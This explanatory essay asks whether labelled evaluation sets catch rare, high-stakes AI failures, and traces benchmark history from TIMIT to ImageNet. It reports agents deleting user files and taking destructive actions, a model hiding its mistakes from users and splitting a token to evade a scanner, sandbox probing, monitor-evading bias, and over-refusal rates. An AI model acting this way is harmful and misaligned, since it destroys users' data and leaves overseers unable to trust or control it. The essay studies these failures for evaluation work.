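# Whether labelled evaluation datasets can capture rare, high-stakes AI failures before deployment

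## Evaluation sets and the three kinds of rare failure

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test cases with a rule for marking each result right or wrong, safe or harmful. Developers of machine-learning systems run these sets before a release to measure how capable a system is and to find out whether it does things it shouldn't. This works well for common errors but less well for failures that are both rare and severe, largely because the sets are small compared with the volume of real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of a set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day. A system can therefore get a perfect score, with every test case marked correctly, and still fail disastrously in its first week of use.

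Suppose an AI assistant renames documents, sorts folders and clears out temporary data on somebody's computer, and must never delete a file without the owner's permission. It learned to do this from a *training set*, a large body of examples. To test it, the developer writes separate cases. Each might include a folder, a request ("tidy up my downloads") and a rule for comparing the files before and after, which counts any file that disappeared without permission as a failure. The recorded verdict is the *label* (in a training set, a label records the right answer). The *judge* reaches the verdict, and can be a person reading the log, a short program comparing two lists, or another language model. The *failure rate* is the share of uses in which the failure occurs, so it depends on what counts as one use. If each task takes thirty commands, one bad deletion in 1,000 tasks is one in 30,000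 commands.

Tests much like this exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released with the company's July 2026 models, describes one in which OpenAI places a user's own changes and data in a working environment, gives the model a task there, and checks whether the model overwrites them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83 on avoiding this damage, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and 0.73 for the small model Luna. A model could avoid all damage by doing nothing, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both solves the task and leaves the user's data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on that measure.

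OpenAI deliberately put vulnerable data in the test tasks, and most real tasks contain no such trap, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that Sol destroys data in 17 of every 100 real tasks. Figures for a different failure in the same document show roughly how much results on a hard test can differ from ordinary use. Sol broke the policy on sexual content in about 5% of cases on a set built from difficult conversations, but in only 0.07% when OpenAI had it answer a broad sample of real past conversations. The second rate is about seventy times lower, though this ratio is loose because OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for behaviour this uncommon. A set of hard cases is good for comparing two models, but it doesn't give their failure rates in ordinary use.

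### Types, instances and severity

In July 2026 developers began to complain that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three separate reports. In one, the damage began after the model had finished the requested task. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* concerns the investor Matt Shumer, who reported losing most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup. Each of these events is an *instance* of the *failure type* "destroying data without permission".

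The distinction matters because a test case is a single instance, while the developer wants to know about the type, and instances of one type can have very little in common. In a case from inside OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find machines with the names it was given, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. A test built around home directories on laptops would not have covered this case.

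Frequency is also separate from severity. In a file assistant, wiping a home directory once in a million tasks may be unacceptable even if losing a cached thumbnail once in a hundred is tolerable. OpenAI sorts misaligned behaviour in its coding traffic into levels from 0 to 4. Most of what it finds is mild, such as overstating success. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 requires the act to be part of a broader misaligned plan, and only artificial cases made to check the monitor have ever triggered it. OpenAI found that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low absolute rate. An average over all levels could easily have hidden this difference.

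### Three ways for a failure to be rare

A failure can be rare because it depends on a *rare situation*, a set of circumstances that seldom arises. *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, describes such a case from September 2026. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make repairs in a set of financial programs, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live files. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 55,550 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted.

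One incident can't show how reliably the agent would repeat this error. But the cleanup did harm only because the folder contained links leading out of it. To reveal the failure, a labelled set would have to include a folder with such a link, and the judge would have to check the files it led to, because a judge that checked only the test folder would have marked the run a success. A handful of runs on such a case might be enough, but the hard part is thinking of the case.

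A *rare response* is a failure on an ordinary request that the system handles properly nearly every time. The test may well include that request. A language model's output depends partly on chance, so the same request can produce many different answers. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour in a single answer its *elicitation probability*, and found many queries for which it was above zero but below 0.01. Some were requests for dangerous chemical instructions, which the model usually refused but occasionally answered.

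Suppose the request "clear out my temporary files" has a one in 10,000 probability of eliciting an unauthorised deletion. A test that runs this exact request once will miss the failure 9,999 times out of 10,000. If a million users each make the request once, there will be about a hundred unauthorised deletions. To catch this failure, evaluators need to run the same request many times or measure how close the model came to the bad output. Adding more varied cases to the set does little to help.

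The home-directory deletions are a plausible real example, though not a pure one. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that they most commonly happened when the user had given the agent full access and switched off its protective sandbox. The model would then try to point HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary directory, and would delete the real home folder by mistake. A tester can reproduce full access without a sandbox, but the model made the faulty redefinition itself during ordinary work. OpenAI called the event extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, and spoke of a "handful" of cases. Without a count of how many similar cleanups ended well, nobody outside the company can say how much of the rarity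 came from the setting and how much from chance.

Another kind of rare failure is the *unseen failure type*, which nobody has yet observed or thought to test for. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, covers a disclosure that OpenAI made in September 2026. When a long task involves more text than a model can handle at once, the model writes a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continues from it. During a training run that ended on 30 May, GPT-5.6 Sol began adding instructions to these summaries for the next copy to conceal mistakes from the user. A monitoring system detected this on 9 July.

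The behaviour in this example wasn't especially infrequent. It appeared in 2.15% of Sol's summaries, or about one in 47, so a set of a few hundred long tasks would probably have produced several instances. But detecting them would also have required a judge that read the summaries, not just the final answers, and a rule that counted such an instruction as a failure. OpenAI did look for novel kinds of misbehaviour before the release and found none, but it searched simulated ChatGPT conversations, which are a different sort of traffic.

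Of the three kinds, an unseen failure type is therefore the hardest for a labelled set to catch, more or less by construction. In a post on how it measures alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), OpenAI says it often creates an evaluation after identifying a failure in a model. Such a test will show whether a known problem has returned. It can catch an unknown problem only if a case happens to provoke it and the judge's instructions are loose enough to flag something nobody described in advance.

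### Too small, or unlike real use

Suppose the file assistant passes every test and then deletes somebody's photographs. Jones and colleagues describe testing and deployment in a way that separates the two possible explanations. The developer tests the system on $m$ requests drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, which describes which requests turn up and how often. Users then send $n$ requests drawn from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$. If a failure is severe enough, the developer cares whether it occurs in even one of the $n$ outputs.

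One explanation is that $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Even if the test cases perfectly represented real use, the failure might not appear among them, because the developer drew a thousand requests and users sent a billion. The other explanation is that $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$ differ, so real requests are more likely to cause the failure than the test cases were.

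24tv.ua also recounts an episode from February 2026 that seems to reflect a difference between test and use. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. She then connected it to her main Gmail account, and it began to delete and archive hundreds of messages while she told it to stop. Some difference between the two mailboxes probably caused the failure, but one successful trial is too small a test to rule out bad luck entirely.

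The remedy depends on why the set missed the failure. If the set was too small, ten times as many cases of the same sort give roughly ten times the chance of meeting a very rare failure. If the set left out folders with links in them, adding ten times as many folders without links won't reveal the failure, but will make the developer more confident. Drawing cases from a trial with real users narrows the gap between test and use, but as Jones and colleagues note, those cases can't reflect later changes in use. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently, even when the cases closely match real ones.

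The difference in size is enormous. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the daily figure at the time, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. This is the most recent well-sourced daily count, but it is probably too low now. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, according to denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. If each of them sends as many messages as the average user did in 2025, the total is above 4 billion a day. It could be higher, since OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after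 signing up than they did at the start.

Even on the old figure, a set of 1,000 cases has one case for every 2.5 million messages that arrive in a day. A failure that affects one message in a million would occur 2,500 times a day, and the set would miss it 999 times in 1,000. Most daily messages don't involve files, so the maker of a file assistant should count file tasks instead. There will be far fewer of them, but each can do more damage than a chat reply.

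An evaluation set on which nothing went wrong can support fairly reliable comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 in September 2026, was significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data in its tests of realistic workplace settings. The November system card for the next generation, which thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, reports that the new models were level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Results like these are decent evidence about which of two models is more careful, at least in situations that resemble the tests. They don't show how often the more careful model will still do something destructive after release, such as wiping a home directory.

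A clean result supports only the claim that, in situations like those in the set, failures the judge can recognise probably occur less often than some ceiling. A thousand cases can't bring that ceiling near one in a million. Whether the ceiling is low enough depends on how many tasks the assistant will carry out and how much harm one failure would do. OpenAI says it bases its release decisions on much more than scores from fixed sets. A developer with a thousand clean runs and a million expected tasks a day has to decide whether to release the assistant anyway, restrict what it can delete, or look for failures in situations the test left out.

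## How labelled data has shaped progress in machine learning

Developers rely on evaluation sets before a release partly because labelled data had worked so well earlier, when the aim was to get machines to recognise speech, handwriting or photographs at all. Researchers trained systems on one part of the data and used another part to find out which system was best. Today's safety tests grew out of that practice, which is newer than machine learning itself. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces learning from labelled examples to the 1950s but dates the use of shared datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s.

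### The common task method

In the 1960s the US government asked John Pierce, a research manager at Bell Labs, to review its spending on machine translation. Pierce thought the field was prone to "glamor and deceit" and that its theories of language impressed people more than its translations did. American funding for it all but vanished for decades. By the mid-1980s artificial intelligence as a whole was short of money. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, attributes this to researchers often promising more than they could deliver. Charles Wayne, who managed speech-recognition research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed stricter testing as a way out. He had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) create and maintain shared collections of recorded speech, and he graded his programme on how well systems recognised that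 speech.

TIMIT, an early collection of recorded speech, came out as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contained about five hours of recordings, with ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. The linguist Mark Liberman later used the name *common task* method for the general arrangement in which competitors work on the same task with the same labelled training data, and a fixed rule determines their scores. A referee runs each system on further labelled cases that no competitor has seen and reports the results.

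Shared labelled data helped dozens of groups lower the same error rate, for fairly mundane reasons. The organiser pays for the labels once, so groups that can't afford labelling can still compete. A team can change its system, run it again and soon know whether the error rate fell, without persuading anyone that its theory of speech is right. Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher quoted in *Datasets*, recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. When one team publishes an improvement, the others adopt it and build on it. Liberman reports that error rates typically fall by a fixed percentage each year, mostly through many small gains, until they reach a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. If an error rate of 10% fell by 20% a year without reaching a floor, it would be about 1% after ten years.

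Small gains only add up if researchers can tell them from luck, and a shared test set is surprisingly good at this. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, work through an example with 10,000 test images, of which one system gets 200 wrong and another 170. Taken separately, with the usual margin of about two standard deviations, the error rates are 2.0% ± 0.28 and 1.7% ± 0.26, and the two ranges overlap. But both systems saw the same images, so every image on which they were both right or both wrong drops out of the comparison. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that only the first system got wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only the second got wrong. With 95% confidence, the first system is worse if

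$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

In the example, $n_{12}$ is 40 and $n_{21}$ is 10, so the left side is 30 and the right side about 12. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this conclusion would hold even if the comparison were one of 4,545 made on the same test set. Estimates of the individual error rates lose precision much sooner. After 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first system's 2% error rate has grown to half a percentage point either way.

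The formula also shows that the advantage disappears when failures are very rare. If a failure occurs once in a million cases, a test of 10,000 cases will very probably record no failures for either system, so it can't be used to tell which is safer.

### Digits, photographs and proteins

Handwritten digits were among the easiest data to label. The US Census Bureau wanted machines to read census forms because, according to NIST, workloads and labour costs were rising while budgets shrank. After the 1990 census, the Bureau and NIST sponsored a contest, and 29 groups from North America and Europe took part. Each group received labelled characters for training and, later, a similar collection for the test. NIST still publishes the full archive as Special Database 19, which contains 810,000 character images from 3,600 writers. The writers copied characters printed on a form, so the form supplied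 most of the correct labels.

MNIST, the most famous offshoot of this archive, was created because the original training and test digits came from different groups of writers. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees had written the training digits, while 500 high-school students had written the test digits, which were substantially harder to read. A score on this split would have mixed up how well a method learns with how well it copes with unfamiliar writers. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun therefore put both groups into both sets, and the version in common use has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. This was sensible for comparing methods, but unfamiliar writers were the main concern for anyone buying a system. The sponsors of the census contest recognised this, and *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues,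 1992) opens with advice to potential buyers to test any system thoroughly on their own data in a realistic setting.

MNIST worked very well for comparing methods. LeCun's public table of results from February 1999, which *Datasets* reproduces, runs from 12.0% error for a simple linear method to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks, and many networks now get below 0.5%. A quarter of a century later, Yadav and Bottou checked these numbers by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the creators had left out of the distributed set. A network with 0.82% error on the original test digits had 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, roughly a third more errors on digits from the same source, though the ranking of methods broadly held.

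However, the ranking of methods on one task doesn't always hold on a harder one. In the 1999 table, support vector machines (a rival family of methods) did about as well as neural networks. *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. The wide gap between the two approaches became clear only with a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 14,197,122 labelled images in ImageNet, in 21,841 categories. Fei-Fei Li's university research group paid for the labels through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. Search engines supplied candidate pictures of a tiger, for example, and workers said whether each one showed a tiger. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. From 2010, an annual challenge used 1,000 of the categories,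 with about 1.2 million training images. Competitors ran their systems on unlabelled test images and sent the answers to a server that held the labels.

The usual measure in the ImageNet contest counts a system as wrong only if the right category is missing from its five best guesses. By 2011 the best error rate was 25.8%. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that in 2012 AlexNet, the only deep neural network in the contest, got 16.4% and beat the runner-up by about ten percentage points. Two years later nearly every entry was a deep network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 3.57% for 2015, compared with about 5% for a trained human, and 2.25% for 2017, the last year of the contest.

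The rankings of the systems proved more reliable than these error rates. *Datasets* discusses a study in which Recht and colleagues gathered new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. A 1973 textbook warned against repeatedly refining a system on the same test data, and researchers have since evaluated models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. The stable rankings suggest that this reuse has done little harm, perhaps because people only publish a result when it clearly beats the previous record.

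Machine learning succeeded at predicting protein structures even though the labels were very expensive. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The label is that shape, which experimenters work out with techniques such as X-ray crystallography, often over months or years. Public research agencies paid for much of this work, and the experimenters deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that began in 1971 with seven structures. By the time the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on it, the archive held roughly 170,000. Its American managers estimated that redoing an average structure would cost about $100,000, which would put the total at some $17 billion, more than any machine-learning group would have paid for its own labels.

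Protein-structure prediction also had a common task, a contest called CASP that has taken place every two years since 1994. Competitors receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins and predict their shapes. Experimenters have found these shapes, or are about to, but haven't yet published them, so hardly anybody knows the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 for how closely its predictions matched the measured shapes. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable with an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

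Labels for rare diseases are costly, and nobody has built a large archive of them. There are several thousand such diseases, each affecting at most one person in 2,000 under the European Union's definition. A label is a confirmed diagnosis, which may require a specialist and a genetic test, and patients often wait years for one. In 2019 Yaron Gurovich and colleagues published DeepGestalt, a system that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The team trained it on about 17,000 images of just over 200 syndromes, or some 80 per syndrome, compared with about 1,200 per category in the ImageNet challenge. The correct syndrome was among its first ten suggestions for 91% of 502 test images. This could help doctors, but only with the small share of rare diseases that have enough photographs to train on. The rarest diseases have the fewest labels, and doctors are least likely to recognise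 them unaided.

### Data, methods and computing power

Histories like these have led some people to say that data matter more than algorithms. Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira argued in a 2009 essay that simple methods with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate methods with less. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Chen Sun and colleagues, 2017) examined how far this holds for images, using 300 million from an internal Google collection. A program had labelled the images using signals from the web, and the researchers estimated that about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

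More data helped, even with labels this noisy. A network trained on the 300 million images and then on ImageNet ranked the right category first for 79.2% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. Across several tasks, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase improved it by about the same amount. This is decent support for collecting more data, but it also shows how much more is needed, since 250 times as many images raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones did, so part of the benefit depended on having the computing power to run them.

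The earlier cases don't fit the slogan well. ImageNet's competitors had more than a million labelled images in both 2010 and 2011, but the best error rate fell by only 2.4 points between those years. It then fell by 9.4 points in a single year, when a different kind of system, the convolutional network AlexNet, was entered. Convolutional networks dated back to the 1980s, but AlexNet's developers trained theirs for five or six days on two graphics cards, which gave them far more computing power than LeCun had when he built his digit readers. In the protein contest, everyone could download the same archive as DeepMind, yet the best scores on the hardest proteins had barely changed for about a decade before 2018.

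The Netflix Prize shows what labelled data can contribute when a good method already exists. From 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its subscribers' film ratings, and released about 100 million past ratings for training. *Datasets* points out that researchers had proposed a technique called matrix factorisation for films as early as 1998, although the contest is often credited with the discovery that it works well for recommendations. Researchers lacked a clear demonstration that it beat the usual approach until the contest's public ranking provided one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* similarly credits ImageNet's shared competition with driving progress that a big dataset alone would not have produced.

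Labelled data were necessary in all these fields, but progress also depended on a method that could use them, enough computing power to run it and a fair way of showing that the method was better.

### Learning without human labels

Language models do most of their training on data that nobody has labelled. Hardt and Recht describe this approach, *self-supervision*, as a way of getting labels from unlabelled data. With text, the model predicts the next word, which is hidden from it and serves as the label, so an ordinary web page supplies hundreds of labels.

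Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software that must pass tests. An early example was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned Go purely by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

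All this made human labels less of a bottleneck in training, but evaluation still needs a standard of correctness. The rules of Go determine who won a game, but a computer's file system doesn't show whether its owner would have wanted a folder deleted. A model's accuracy at predicting the next word doesn't show this either, because the web contains plenty of bad advice about deleting files.

Wrong labels also do more damage in a test than in training, because each one directly affects the score. Sun's network could learn even though a fifth of its labels were wrong, presumably because many of the mistakes cancelled out over millions of examples.

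### Mistakes in the answer key

Even highly regarded evaluation sets contain many such mistakes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Software developers had screened all 500 problems beforehand, hence the name. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder, it found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362, because OpenAI picked the suspicious ones. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty.

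The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could inflate their scores by letting them answer from memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath is a set of a few hundred very hard mathematics problems, many at research level, that experts wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. A program can check the answers. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. An error in a problem needn't mean that the recorded answer was wrong, so at most 42% of the labels were wrong. These errors occurred even though the experts wrote the problems with great care, and most evaluation sets get much less attention.

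Errors in test sets went unnoticed for a long time because few people wonder whether the remaining problems are solvable when the best model solves only one in twenty. Suppose 2% of the cases in a set have faulty labels that mark a correct answer as wrong. These labels cause only about one in sixteen of the recorded failures for a system that really fails on 30% of cases, but four in five for a system that really fails on 0.5%. Such faults account for a good part of Liberman's floor, the level at which the error rate stops falling because of the quality of the data.

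Labelling errors are a much bigger problem when failures are rare, because the true failure rate is far below the error rate. If a file assistant makes an unauthorised deletion once in 10,000 tasks and the test wrongly marks one harmless task in 100 as a failure, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real deletion. Someone could check every alarm by hand, but they would still miss any real deletion that the test didn't flag.

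### When labelled sets work

Labelled datasets worked well in these fields because the cases of interest were frequent, answers were easy to check, and the task stayed the same. All three conditions hold less well for rare, severe failures, though to different degrees.

The frequency of a failure matters because researchers improve a system by studying its remaining errors. The winner of the final ImageNet competition had an error rate of 2.25%, so it still made about 2,250 mistakes on 100,000 test images, which gave researchers plenty to compare and learn from. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks would probably not appear in a test of that size, leaving the developer with nothing to study. Rare diseases present the same problem in training data, although each patient does eventually come to a clinic with symptoms.

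Checking predictions can be easy partly because someone else has already paid to produce the correct answers. Determining a protein structure is expensive, but once it is in the archive, a program can score any number of predictions against it with little effort. A program can just as easily compare files before and after a file assistant acts. Deciding whether the owner had agreed to a deletion is harder, because the judge has to read the conversation and sometimes guess what the owner meant. In severe cases, the damage may also lie outside the area the judge checks, as it did when Claude Code followed links out of a test folder and into live files.

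Comparing results over time requires a stable task, which is easy to overlook because digits and tigers don't change. A digit handwritten for the 1990 census still has the same correct label, so results from 1999 and today are comparable. AI agents change every few months, as do their tools and permissions. Developers also train against the failures they find, so the next model may pass last year's cases but fail in new ways, which makes those cases a poor guide to its overall failure rate.

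Whether a developer can collect enough examples of a rare failure to study depends on why it is rare. The developer can build many test cases around a known rare situation, or repeat an ordinary request tens of thousands of times if it only occasionally leads to a failure. A program can check the results if the failures leave a clear trace. These methods don't work for a type of failure nobody has seen, because the developer doesn't know which cases to build or repeat and has no rule for labelling a failure.

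## Defining the failure and labelling it

Two people who both worry that a file assistant might destroy somebody's data can still disagree about whether a particular run was a failure. The assistant might have moved a folder to the trash, where its owner can restore it for thirty days, or deleted a file that a script would recreate in a minute. The developer needs a written rule for such cases before seeing any results, because it's tempting to excuse a borderline deletion when it would be the only failure in the results. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers studying how AI affects its users to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

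### A rule for deleted files

For the file assistant, the rule might be:

> A task is a failure if a command from the assistant removes or overwrites a file that the owner had not agreed to lose, and the owner cannot restore it from the trash or a backup within an hour. Temporary files that the assistant created during the task do not count. The judge sees the whole conversation, every command with its output, and a list of all files on the disk before and after.

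The harmful outcome here is the loss of the file, and the hour is the severity threshold. It is arbitrary, but any fixed limit is better than leaving each judge to decide what "serious" means. The exclusion keeps ordinary tidying from making up most of the count. The list covers the whole disk because a cleanup can follow links out of its own folder.

This rule counts outcomes and ignores attempts, which may be a mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. When its commands kept hanging, the model issued another that would have killed every process it had permission to kill in that environment. The command timed out and never ran, and OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity. Under this rule, the incident is a pass, though the next such command might well run.

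Counting attempts as failures can raise a model's failure rate more than tenfold. In Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed-off areas of a computer), with something useful left just outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside, tried to reach something there or succeeded 21 to 32% of the time, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Anthropic counted actual misuse separately. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives that rate as 0.6 to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, and 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. A reader who saw only one of the two measures could judge the newer models either reckless or careful.

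When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the looser figure fell to about 2% or less, so much of the looking around probably came from uncertainty about the limits. File deletion can have the same problem, because the rule depends on what the owner "had not agreed to lose". If the test cases leave the owner's wishes unclear, the failure rate will count bad guesses as well as disobedience.

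The evaluation also needs a label for needless refusals, because the rate of unsafe completions doesn't measure them. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe completion rate of only 4%, but it completed just 72% of the harmless tasks and had an over-refusal rate of 17%.

### One response, a conversation or a whole task

Under the rule above, labels apply to whole tasks. Many safety tests label single responses instead, which takes less work and is usually good enough for a failure that fits into one answer, such as instructions for making a poison. Labelling single responses works badly when the harm builds up over several exchanges.

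Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises single-prompt tests. Its recommendations draw on the company's own experience, not a controlled experiment. In one example, as Business Standard recounts it, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but the conversation as a whole can reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people.

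Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user. The second model reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. Specialists such as psychologists or biologists help decide which responses are appropriate. As Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, refusing isn't always appropriate, because a model that refused every question about suicide could score well on refusals while leaving people in crisis without help.

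Several experiments support the criticism of single prompts. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used one language model to press three others for harmful answers and a classifier to label every response. On the first turn, 85 to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the model and the request. That range fell to 38 to 61% by turn 11 and 15 to 44% by turn 101. The experiment used only two harmful requests and an adversary that never stopped pressing, so these numbers don't describe ordinary users. But they suggest that a safe first response is very weak evidence that the hundredth will be safe.

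Labelling conversations instead of single requests can also change which model looks safer. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on both isolated requests and continuing conversations. The two rankings broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.732, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third place to eighth. ImageNet's model rankings held up on new photographs because the task stayed the same, but moving from single requests to conversations changes the task.

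When one unsafe response fails a whole conversation, longer conversations fail more often even if the model gets no worse. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, about 10% of ten-response conversations will fail, and 63% of hundred-response ones. A conversation-level failure rate therefore means little without the conversation length. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, deals with this by generating 1,300 separate dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. Its judge must cite the turns that justify any unsafe label, so a person can check the verdict without rereading the whole dialogue.

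Agents are the hardest case, because they may run hundreds of commands without anyone watching. While working on a problem, OpenAI's long-running model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole string. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

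The home directory deletions had a similar structure. Redefining the HOME variable and removing a temporary directory are both routine, so a judge given only one of these commands could easily have passed it. It could recognise the danger only with evidence that the variable still pointed to the owner's real files when the deletion ran.

A test that stops early can miss failures, just as a judge that sees too little can. Among 16 unsafe runs that *BLINDSPOT* examined, none had failed in the first four turns, three had failed by turn 5, and half had failed by turn 11. The last failed at turn 19. The sample is small, but stopping after ten turns would have labelled at least half of these runs safe. Some of the agents refused at first and complied later.

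Attackers can exploit this. In *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, Petersen describes STING, a framework from the Swiss university EPFL that breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests and adapts them as it goes. Across 176 scenarios, some agents completed harmful tasks about twice as often as in single-prompt tests.

Labelling whole tasks takes more work than labelling single commands, because each label requires a long run and a judge that can follow it. It's still the right choice for the file assistant, because the owner cares whether the files are intact when the task ends. The judge can also cite the command that did the damage, so the developer gets the detail that labels on single commands would have given.

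### Failures that depend on intent

Comparing the disk before and after a task reveals a missing file whatever the reason for the deletion, but the reason can affect what the developer should do next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to monitoring notifications. A misunderstanding like this calls for a different remedy from a deliberate attempt to escape monitoring, even though the alerts are off in both cases.

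Deception is defined partly by intent. Suppose the assistant deletes the owner's photographs during a cleanup, then reports that the cleanup went well and nothing is missing. It may have lied, or it may have misread its own logs. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reserves the term strategic fabrication for cases where a model generates false information because doing so advances an objective. The false report alone doesn't show whether the assistant had such an objective. Omissions are even harder to label, because the judge has to decide whether the model deliberately withheld each missing fact or merely left it out.

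Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they need to evaluate detectors of *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. Such a detector might be a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. To test it, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues doubt that existing collections contain suitable ones.

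Part of the difficulty is telling a plan from a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to tell which. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This got past the monitor, but it doesn't show whether the model was concealing its reasons or had just acquired a habit.

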